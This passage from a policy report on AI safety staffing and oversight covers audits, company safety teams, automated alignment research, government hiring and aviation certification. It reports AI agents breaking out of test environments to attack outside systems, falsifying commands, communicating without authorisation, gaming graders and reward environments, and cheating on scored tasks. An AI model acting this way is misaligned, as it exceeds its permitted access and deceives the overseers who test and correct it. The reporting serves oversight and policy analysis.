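Some conflicts over confidentiality may have technical solutions. In summer 2026 AVERI tested a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside a secure computing environment that hid AVERI's questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. The test used less than 5% more computing power than an ordinary one. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review, which need both legal and technical knowledge. AVERI could not inspect all of the code, and it had to trust Google's own services to confirm what was running.

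Brundage suggests that the industry could pay for audits through a common fund, or that developers could pay their auditors but not choose them. Either rule would do more than a promise of editorial independence to keep payment from influencing the audit, because an auditor would no longer lose business by reporting bad news. Someone other than the developer would then have to choose the auditor, which is hard for a state without its own experts.

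On 27 November the AI Office invited experts to a January 2027 online workshop on embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what access evaluators should have, on what grounds a company could delay or redact a report, and whether evaluators should rotate or observe cooling-off periods. Rotation would help to keep evaluators independent but would leave fewer of these scarce experts available. If each evaluator worked for two years and then had to stay away from all developers for one, a third would be unavailable at any time. Letting them move straight to a different developer would avoid most of that loss, if the companies accepted it.

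The Commission also asks whether a regulator such as the AI Office could grade the evaluators. METR already advises the Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, so the Office could end up grading one of its own advisers.

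## Safety teams inside the AI companies

The developers' own staff still do most of the safety work on frontier models. Outside evaluators work on a model for a few weeks or months, while employees watch the training, choose the tests and fix what goes wrong. Under European and Californian rules, employees are now also expected to document this work and answer for it to regulators. AI companies can outbid everyone else for people who know both safety and regulation, so if even they can't find enough, higher pay alone won't end the shortage.

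### What the rules ask of employees

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 has been binding since January 2026, and its main duties apply to companies above the same computing and revenue thresholds that the Illinois law uses.

| Task | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | Expertise it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Define acceptable risk in advance and release a model only if it meets that standard | Publish a framework and follow it | Both, because each threshold must be testable and defensible |
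| Evaluations | Test throughout the model's life and report to the AI Office | Publish a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Mainly technical |
| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Both, at short notice |
| Questions from regulators | Keep records and hand them over on request | Face fines of up to $1 million per violation in cases brought by the attorney general | Mainly regulatory, with engineers checking the answers |

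Most leading developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one. Companies still choose how much risk to accept, but CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, points out that under the Code they can't easily adjust the limit when a launch is near. This makes the limits harder to draft. A limit such as "significant help to a novice attacker" is difficult to test, while "solves 60% of these tasks" is easy to test but may mean little a year later. The drafter needs to know how evaluations go wrong and how a regulator would interpret the limit.

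The paperwork is also heavy. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was 186 pages long, and the company issues one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Incident reporting probably needs combined expertise most. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so only the fourth kind could apply. An engineer would have to judge whether the agents that falsified commands were deceiving OpenAI or only the automatic scorer, and a lawyer whether a hacking exercise counts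 as a test designed to provoke deception. Under EU law, the lawyer would also have to consider that the AI Act generally exempts research and tests before a model's release in Europe, as The Indian Express reports.

California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the company discovers the incident, so a company with too few people reading its logs gets more time to report. The first of Anthropic's three break-ins happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months, as Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) noted in a letter to the company.

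Casar also complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of his earlier questions, including how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environment. California's attorney general says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A staff shortage could delay an answer, but it doesn't explain withholding logs a company already has, which looks more like a lawyer's decision.

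### How many people do this work

No developer appears to publish a full count of its safety and compliance staff. In March 2026, Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* gave a rough estimate for four of them. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of the 373 and xAI two or three, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

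| Company | What is known | What is undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 200 people on safety | Number of compliance staff |
| Anthropic | Moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in 2026, then began moving over 100 more | Total safety and compliance staff |
| Google DeepMind | Part of the 170 above | Any figure of its own |
| xAI | Two or three people, by Olson's estimate | Any figure of its own |
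| Meta | Outside Olson's count | Total safety and compliance staff |

The OpenAI figure of 200 has the best support. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, gave it during the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, according to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. He described separate teams for safeguards and evaluations, the company's safety framework, alignment, the rules for model behaviour, and investigations. These are mostly technical jobs. The people who write to regulators probably work in legal and policy departments and aren't counted in the 200.

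"Safety" also means different things at different companies. Anthropic expects many of the goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* to need large efforts across departments, so a count of specialists leaves out much of the work. But a team of two or three, as at xAI, could not carry out the tasks in the first table, even with help from other departments. xAI fell from fourth to seventh place in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and received a failing grade, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The ranking does not measure staffing directly, so it only loosely supports Olson's estimate for xAI.

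In 2024, OpenAI closed two teams that worked on the risks of very advanced AI, and 14 of its about 30 safety researchers left, according to Longterm Wiki. Kolter said other teams had taken over some of the research. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. An Anthropic researcher left in September because he did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI.

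Companies also recruit people with government experience. Anthropic hired Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, to help steer its work with governments. In 2025 he co-led the expert report on frontier AI that shaped SB 53. Few people know better what the state's legislators meant by that law, which regulates Anthropic.

### Anthropic's 150 engineers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes how the company responded to its models' unauthorised actions in tests. It paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its internal ones. It also paused the riskier environments, the artificial task settings in which a model practises during reinforcement learning, for several weeks.

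The post also revealed that about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy. The move was part of a security drive that began in early April, because Anthropic expected its new Mythos model to attract well-resourced attackers. Some researchers moved as well, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. Most had done so by early summer, before Anthropic knew about the break-ins, so the move was not a response to those incidents.

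Anthropic had enough skilled people for ordinary security work, but not enough of their time was free. It already employed engineers who could block outgoing network traffic, retire old systems and reduce the number of accounts with access to model weights. It moved them to this work within months, and the main drawback was delayed products. A government testing centre with 30 employees can't do the same, because it has no product engineers to reassign.

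The incidents went undetected despite the drive. Anthropic says it missed evaluations, especially those run by outside contractors, and generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. More engineers could have read more transcripts, but someone first had to recognise that a hacking test in a contractor's system was a danger to the public. Anthropic's specialists had not foreseen the models' behaviour either. In a later assessment, the company admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

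Anthropic found it harder to expand its review of training environments. If a model can cheat in an environment and still earn the reward, it may learn to cheat elsewhere. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to judge each one its automated monitors flagged. In April it stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. Even then, some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

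The number of reviewers a company needs depends on how fast it builds environments. Suppose it adds 400 a week, its monitors flag 10% of them, and a specialist needs four hours to review each warning. Only the 10% comes from Anthropic's experience; the other figures are illustrative. The reviews would take 160 hours a week, enough work for four people. If AI tools let engineers build environments three times as fast, the company would need 12 reviewers. It could instead build fewer environments, so part of the apparent shortage of experts comes from the company's choice of how fast to build.

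Anthropic doesn't explain why reviewers dismissed correct warnings. The reviewers may have lacked experience or time, or been reluctant to delay a colleague's project. Training would help with inexperience, but only a change of priorities would help with the other two problems. Engineers can replace specialists where someone has already written down what a good result looks like, such as a network that blocks all outgoing traffic. They are less useful for judging whether a strange result matters, and someone experienced has to teach them how.

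*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reported that at the end of November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from that month to January and began moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects. That is more than half of Olson's March estimate for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Dario Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic evidently found it quicker to reassign its own staff than to hire specialists, even though it can pay very high salaries.

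### Experts who depend on their employer

A strong argument for having many safety experts inside the companies is that they can find and fix problems during training. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview, still in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It had apparently learned to please whoever was grading its work. The company discarded three days of training and changed the training environments. Someone who tested only the finished model might have seen the behavior without knowing its cause, and a regulator would have had to prove a breach before ordering a change.

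Employees can also run experiments that outsiders can't. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that it knew were open to cheating, to find out whether bad environments had contributed to the incidents. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment required the company's weights, its faulty environments and a lot of computing power. The people who ran it would lose access to all three if a regulator hired them away.

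Safety experts at AI companies depend on the company whose product they judge. Frontier companies pay partly in shares, and Anthropic's have traded publicly since 19 November. The company was worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading and later about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A researcher who recommends delaying a model may therefore reduce the value of her own savings. She may still recommend the delay, but regulators can't tell from outside how often researchers in her position have stayed quiet.

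Safety staff at AI companies can feel vulnerable in their jobs. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, officially for mishandling sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. He says the company never told him what he had done wrong, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. An employee who has to share information with investigators and also protect company secrets needs precise written rules, which would have to be drafted by someone who understands both the inquiry and the law.

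The shortage gives safety staff some protection. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies worry their employees will come to see them as the villains, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. An expert whom every rival wants to hire can object with less risk to her career. But her best threat is to resign, and after she does, she can no longer see what the company is doing.

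Whistleblower laws are meant to let people object without resigning. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly update their directors on what people report.

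The law does not list outside evaluators among the people who can receive protected disclosures, so it would not clearly have covered Korbak's conversations with METR. It also helps only people who recognise a danger and can explain it to an official, and the official needs enough technical knowledge to act on it. A bipartisan federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has been before Congress since May 2025 with no sign of a vote. Wiblin reports that Anthropic has circulated a draft federal law that would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. If Congress passed it, much of SB 53 would no longer apply.

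Better reporting lines inside a company could matter more, because they can work before any harm occurs. Casar's letter cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams noticed the agents' unauthorised communication in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but that senior staff never learned how significant it was. OpenAI had people who could see the problem but lacked a dependable way to get their observation to someone who could stop the tests. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state goes further and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, though no court has tested the claim.

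OpenAI has since introduced a monitoring tool that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If they can't resolve the alert in that time, the tool pauses the work automatically, Fortune reported. This is a sensible change because a junior employee no longer has to persuade a manager to stop an expensive run, and someone has to justify restarting it. The company still decides what triggers an alert, and outsiders would need access to check whether it had made the tool less sensitive before an important deadline.

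### Can AI do the safety work?

If AI systems could do safety research, a few experts might be able to supervise work that now needs hundreds. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of this idea at Anthropic. They asked AI agents to train small models out of ten known faults, such as deception, flattery of the user and cheating for rewards.

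For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up. If a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read one another's findings before trying again. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions in training.

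The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method had closed:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a model from 40% to 70% on a test would therefore score 0.5. For each fault, the researchers combined the scores from three to five tests using the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the corresponding root. A method with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 gets zero overall, so an agent can't win by improving on only some of the tests.

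The agents improved the models on all ten faults. Their leading methods also worked on a test they had never seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also collected 30 ideas for fixing seven of the faults from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

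Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans had up to eight hours and one attempt each, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates the winner's quality. If random error had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would on average score about 13 points too high. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat there.

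In its summary, Anthropic highlights that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and humans closed 20%. But the human figure is the average of six people's ideas. When Anthropic compares the best automated method with the best human one, the automated method has an advantage of only 20%.

Cost is a clearer advantage. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the chips, which is less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. In a separate trial, a weaker Claude model spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, nearly as much as the 72% that Anthropic's full training closed in the released model. The trial covered only the ten chosen faults, so it doesn't show that an agent could replace the people who do that training.

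The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a better score by chance. Another Opus 4.8 program checked for cheating, and it would probably miss more if a model tried hard to hide it.

All of this depended on people having already identified the fault and built a way to measure it. Anthropic's auditors had no test that revealed in advance the behaviour behind the summer's incidents, so automated researchers would have had no test score to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests, let agents search for methods, and then refine the results. That would save much routine work, but the most experienced specialists would be as scarce as before, and demand for them might rise.

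Developers gain more from this than overseers do. Anthropic has released the software, so UK AISI or a university could use it on models with public weights. But it works by retraining a model, and an overseer normally doesn't have a frontier model's weights or a reason to retrain it. An overseer could instead adapt the approach to search for weaknesses, or use agents to read transcripts, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. The overseer would then probably depend on a developer's model to judge a developer, and an official would still have to explain the finding in court.

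Overseers could benefit indirectly from automated safety work. If a few days of it can greatly reduce a well-known fault, a company that releases a model with that fault will find it harder to claim it followed the state of the art. A regulator might then need to show only that the fault was measurable and the remedy was public, which is easier than inventing a remedy.

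## Fellows and short-term appointments in Washington

A government that cannot hire enough permanent experts can bring them in temporarily. In Washington, fellowship programmes place technologists in congressional offices, and federal agencies appoint specialists for a few weeks, months or years. These posts might attract people who would never give up a career at an AI company or a university. But many temporary experts have another employer to go back to, and conflict-of-interest rules restrict people from AI companies the most.

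### Why Congress has so few technical staff

The draft Great American AI Act is nearly 270 pages long, and few of the congressional staff who have to assess it have a technical background. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, describes in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* staff who come to him because their boss wants to do something on AI and has given them no other direction. He sees a shortage of technical people, especially on the right.

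Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, blames the structure of the American system. In a parliamentary system, civil servants in the executive develop much of the policy. Congress writes the laws itself, but its members come from many backgrounds, and few of them or their staff follow the latest science.

Congress can't match the salaries and shares that Google, Nvidia or OpenAI offer. But a member's office needs an adviser who knows which questions to ask and which answers to distrust, even if that person couldn't run a frontier evaluation. For example, an adviser who had tested models would probably have noticed that Illinois's audit law doesn't say whether auditors may use the developer's model. Many more people could do that job, and some of them would accept public pay.

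Politics is probably the bigger obstacle. Kosar points out that Congress can make its support agencies as large as it likes, and that spending on the legislative branch is a tiny share of the federal budget. Voters often assume Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians will argue for more.

### What Congress lost in 1995

Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years, ranging from quick responses to long studies that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The heads of congressional committees requested the work, and a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators approved it. Congress closed the office in 1995 as part of Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government.

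As a result, committees lost advisers who worked for Congress and had nothing to sell. The balanced board had also made it harder for either party to dismiss a finding as the other side's propaganda. Kosar wants a broker to fill this role again and help legislators understand "what they're not being told".

The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta together spent about $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, though only part of that concerned AI. Zach Graves, Hammond's colleague, thinks an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million. He also thinks it would need a different design, because committees matter less in Congress than they did in the 1990s.

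The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 to take on some of the old work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Germany kept its equivalent of the OTA, and its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched. That is still too slow for judging a particular frontier model, so a revived OTA would be more useful for questions that change slowly, such as what access an auditor needs.

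### Fellowships and company briefings

Fellowships now fill part of the gap. TechCongress places technologists in the offices of members of Congress, and the Horizon Fellowship places experts on emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship instead trains mid-career people who already work in Congress or the administration, so it spreads knowledge among existing staff but does not add new staff.

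How much a placement programme adds depends heavily on how many fellows stay. Suppose, for illustration, that a programme places 20 people a year for one year each, and that a third of them then work in Congress for three more years. After a few years, Congress would have about 40 people from the programme (20 current fellows and about 20 former ones), or one for every 13 members. If nobody stayed, it would have only the 20 current fellows, all still learning the legislative process. The fellows who stay are also the most likely to develop expertise in both AI safety and regulation, because a year is enough time to learn how Congress works but probably not to become good at drafting legislation.

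Private donors or technology companies pay for many such fellowships, and critics say the programmes too often have links to the tech industry. A donor can have influence without giving fellows instructions, because it can choose which programmes to support, and the programmes choose who reaches Congress. A fellow who hopes to work for an AI company afterwards also has a reason to avoid offending potential employers.

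Kosar, who has no stake in a fellowship, considers these programmes broadly positive, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. Supporters can also point out that a fellow works in the office every day, which gives the member time to notice a bias and seek a second opinion. But Kosar asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". An office that takes a fellow could at least disclose who pays for the position and keep the fellow away from bills that directly affect the donor.

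The usual alternative to a fellow is a briefing from a company. Transformer reports that Congress relies on company-sponsored briefings where it lacks technical knowledge, and that their messages inevitably match the sponsors' interests. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which employs many people who understand chips but also makes its money selling them, so its advice on export rules is hardly neutral. A fellow with some ties to industry is probably less biased than a company's own lobbyist. The two sources also overlap, because FAI co-sponsors a network that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

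### The AI Talent Surge

The executive branch made its largest attempt to recruit AI staff under President Biden, whose executive order of October 2023 launched a National AI Talent Surge. According to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), the government had hired at least 172 people by the end of March 2024. Agencies hired more than 150 of them directly, and the rest came through programmes that lend technologists to agencies. Civilian agencies planned to hire over 500 more by September 2025 and said they needed another 350.

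Few of these people seem to have worked on overseeing AI companies. The surge was meant to help the government use AI, build its capacity to regulate AI, and support research. The task force didn't say how many people it hired for each purpose, but most of its examples concern the government's own use of AI. The Department of Homeland Security recruited 50 technologists for its AI Corps, to work on air travel, border security, child exploitation and cyber threats. Others helped to speed up permits or make the electricity grid more resilient. Several wrote policy, but mainly on how the government should use AI. The total of 172 also includes "AI-enabling" staff such as product managers and recruiters.

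The response to the surge suggests that people with general AI skills are willing to work for the government. Two of the fellowship programmes received more than 2,500 applications for AI-related posts in two weeks, and had about 86 such posts to fill that year. However, hiring alone did not make the recruits effective. The task force surveyed 161 federal employees, and about half said they lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI.

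President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration then cut the federal workforce. New federal employees serve a probationary period of up to three years in some agencies, when managers can dismiss them more easily. Many of the surge's recruits had held their jobs for less than a year. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), it is unclear how many of them the government lost for this reason. Some of the AI Corps' roughly 50 members resigned or accepted the administration's offer of deferred resignation.

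Recruitment also slowed. Agencies posted 318 technical job listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024, or about 26 a month. Between January 2025 and mid-April 2026, they posted 160 listings for full-time jobs that required AI expertise, or about 10 a month. The counts may use slightly different definitions, but the fall is too large for that to explain all of it.

The administration still wanted technical recruits, and in December 2025 it announced the US Tech Force, which is to bring in cohorts of 1,000 fellows for one or two years each. The programme drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Like the surge, it is mainly meant to help agencies use technology. Brookings argues that fixed-term appointments work better alongside experienced permanent staff, and the government had just lost some of those staff. A new fellow with nobody to learn from may spend much of a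 one-year term finding out how the agency works.

### A reserve for emergencies

In November 2025 the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, published a plan for bringing in outside experts within days or weeks of an AI crisis. Its scenarios include a hostile group using a frontier model to speed up cyberattacks, and an AI agent that escapes its limits and spreads across networks. CAISI, the government's own testing body, had just over 20 staff at the time and could not handle such a crisis alone.

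The main proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. The government would choose experts from companies, universities and non-profits, obtain their security clearances in advance and leave them in their normal jobs until it needed them. A single office would assign them so that agencies didn't bid against one another during an emergency. Reservists would have job protection similar to that of military reservists and would train together, perhaps twice a year. The institute suggests holding the exercises alongside big AI conferences, which many reservists would attend anyway.

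Where the corps is housed could affect who joins. The Department of Homeland Security has the most experience of emergencies, but some researchers at frontier companies told the institute that they would be less willing to serve under it because of its bureaucracy and the work it does. The White House has more prestige, but a new president could easily drop the programme. CAISI understands the subject best but has little experience of crises and hardly any staff to spare.

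In March 2026, Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood made a similar proposal in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump. Their Tech Force Reserve would let technologists work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving the private sector. They want Congress to authorise $100 million for a trial at the Pentagon, to cover pay and security clearances.

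The $100 million would pay for about 970 reservists who each served the maximum of 130 days, not counting benefits or office costs. A reservist paid at the top of the general pay scale, $195,200 a year, would earn about $97,600 in that time, and a first top-secret clearance costs a little over $5,000. Probably fewer than 970 Americans can test frontier models and are free to do so, but the Pentagon wants people who can help it use AI, and there are many more of those.

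Neither plan would do much for routine oversight. The Institute for Law & AI wants people who can diagnose and contain a technical failure, and it leaves preventing such failures to others. A case against a developer can last for years, and the agency would need its technical witness long after the 130 days ran out. The institute's interviewees also said that people with top-level expertise in both AI and another field, such as cybersecurity or biology, are exceedingly rare. They are valuable in a crisis partly because they can translate between specialists, who take longer to develop a common language than most crises last. Engineers and lawyers probably take that long too, which is a good reason to include lawyers in the exercises.

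Reservists would also have only the access the government could get for them. A reserve could probably have sent investigators to OpenAI within days of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI could still have limited what they examined.

### Three ways to appoint an outsider

The Institute for Law & AI compares three legal routes that skip the government's ordinary competition for jobs.

| Route | Who is eligible | Usual speed | Pay | Main limits |
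|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | 3 to 6 months, sometimes a year | The agency and the home employer divide the cost as they wish | No company staff; two years, with one extension of up to two more |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | Can be quick, but needs internal review | Up to about $163,000 a year, or unpaid | May not do the work of the agency's regular employees |
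| Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring rules | Depends on the exception; most allow company staff | Weeks or months | The general pay scale | The exception for critical needs allows at most 60 days a year |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act suits experts from METR or a university, who can keep their existing salaries and do almost any work except supervise federal employees. But it excludes Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where much of the relevant experience is. Either side can also end the arrangement at any time, so in a crisis a university might recall its experts if it decided it needed them more than the government did.

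Expert appointments are open to company staff, but appointees may not do regular employees' work. This is a serious problem for a testing centre, whose regular employees test models. Schedule A has no such ban, and the government's personnel office can add exceptions to it without asking Congress, so it may be the easiest of the three to adapt.

Agencies can offer retention bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with the personnel office's approval, according to Salvador and colleagues. But an employee's total pay normally can't exceed $250,600 a year, about a quarter of a $1 million package at an AI company. The personnel office can lift that limit for a few critical jobs. Salvador and colleagues propose letting the head of each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay scales, as the Pentagon already can for other specialists.

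Security clearance can take longer than the appointment. A secret clearance usually takes several months, and a top-secret one with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Only US citizens are eligible, and non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. Past drug use can also be a problem, and agencies apply different standards. An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict it so heavily that the expert can do little useful work. Clearing people in advance, as both plans would allow, is the most practical remedy.

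### A researcher with shares in her employer

Suppose a safety researcher works for a frontier company that pays her $1 million a year. She is a US citizen and holds $3 million in the company's shares. A third of these are unvested, so she will receive them only if she stays. The federal testing centre asks her to work full-time for six months and help test several new models, including her employer's.

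The agency first needs a legal way to appoint her. It can't use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act because her employer is a business. An appointment under Schedule A's exception for critical needs would end after 60 days. An expert appointment could last six months, but the centre would have to define her duties so that they didn't overlap with those of its regular testers. Schedule A also has an exception for exchange programmes with industry, which allows appointments of up to four years. That exception would fit best if the centre had already set up such a programme.

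The next question is whether she can be a special government employee. This is a status that an agency can give to temporary staff, and its conflict-of-interest rules are somewhat less strict. The agency must expect her to serve no more than 130 days in any 365. Six months of full-time work comes to

26 weeks × 5 days = 130 days

so she just qualifies. Public holidays would leave a few days to spare, but working several weekends would use them up. If her work unexpectedly took longer, she would keep the status for the rest of that 365-day period. An agency that planned on seven months from the start would have to treat her as a regular employee.

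| | Special government employee | Regular employee |
|---|---|---|
| Company salary for days of government work | She may keep it | She must give it up |
| Early vesting, so that she can sell her shares | The company may offer it | It may count as illegal outside pay |
| Official work that directly affects the company's value | A crime, unless she gets a waiver | The same |
| Representing the company to the government later on a matter she handled | Permanently barred | The same |

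The special status solves most of the pay problem. If her company agrees, she can draw her normal salary and government pay at the same time. As a regular employee, she would give up about $500,000 over the six months and earn less than $100,000, even at the top of the general pay scale.

The status doesn't solve the problem of her shares. Federal criminal law forbids government employees from participating personally and substantially in any matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. A test that could delay her employer's next model would very likely count. The rule also covers unvested shares, because a potential conflict begins when she is awarded them.

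Selling the shares would not be enough, because the law also counts her outside employer's financial interests as her own, and she plans to return to that job. To test her employer's model without a waiver, she would have to sell her shares and resign, which would defeat the purpose of a short appointment. The agency could instead keep her away from that model, but a bad result for a rival might raise the value of her shares. An ethics lawyer would have to decide whether that effect was direct enough to matter. The safest work for her would be building testing tools or training the centre's staff, which would be useful but isn't what the centre asked for.

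Many people in her position would refuse. If she sold her shares, she would lose any later rise in their price for six months' work, and she might spend most of those months waiting for a clearance. When she returned, she could never represent her company to the government on any test she had worked on, and a cautious employer might keep her away from the subject entirely. She would also know that Collin Burns lost the job of running the centre after four days. Her company also has reasons to refuse, because it would lose a senior researcher and might worry about what she would learn of its rivals or reveal to them.

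These rules have a good purpose, since the public would be right to distrust a safety test run by someone who owns $3 million of the company's shares. The agency could grant a waiver, but only after reviewing that person's case, which takes time in an emergency.

Borrowing someone from METR would be much simpler. She could keep her salary under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and would probably have no shares in an AI company, so the clearance would be the main obstacle. But such organisations are small, and their staff are already in heavy demand.

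An agency could also hire a firm as a contractor. The rules on shares owned by government employees generally don't apply to a contractor's staff, though the agency must still watch for conflicts of interest involving the firm. Contractors can advise officials but can't make the government's decisions. The agency must also have employees who know enough to question that advice, so a testing centre with no experts of its own couldn't properly use contractors.

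## Aviation: the US regulator and Boeing's own engineers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft design is safe enough to carry passengers in the United States. For the Boeing 737 MAX, it let Boeing employees approve much of the design on its behalf. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Several official inquiries then examined how the FAA had approved the software involved in the crashes, so the public knows far more about this failure than about any failure of AI oversight.

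### Why the FAA delegated its work

*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) traces the practice to the 1920s, when federal agencies used private individuals to help inspect and test aircraft. In the 1940s the government began appointing "designees" to give certain approvals, and many of them worked for manufacturers. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, which lets it delegate a broad range of certification work to a company. The company's employees must do this work independently of their employer, and the FAA can reverse their decisions or withdraw the authority.

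The FAA defended delegation mainly on cost. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in March 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion, the trade publication AIN (2019) reported. rdnewsnow's *FAA defends its reliance on aircraft makers to certify jets* (2019) gives the figure as $1.8 billion a year. The FAA's certification service had about 1,350 staff and a budget of about $260 million in 2021, so it would have had to grow roughly eightfold. Elwell was defending the system, and his estimate may be high, but even half as many recruits would have more than quadrupled the staff.

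The FAA also had trouble keeping up with the industry's knowledge. *Aircraft Certification* (1993), testimony from Congress's audit agency, GAO, cites a 1980 National Academy of Sciences study which found that the FAA's certification staff were far less competent than the engineers they regulated. The FAA had started a programme of in-house experts in 1979 to help its staff, but by 1993 it had still not filled all the posts. It was then delegating up to 95% of certification work, and GAO also criticised its poor technical training and high turnover. In one two-year period, only 1% of the FAA engineers who approved aircraft software took a course on the subject, according to McDermott's *Is The FAA Up To The Job?*.

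GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2004) explains that delegation lets the FAA concentrate its few specialists on the most safety-critical work, such as new and complex designs. But the FAA must first recognise which parts of a design are critical, and it failed to do so for one part of the 737 MAX.

### How MCAS became more dangerous

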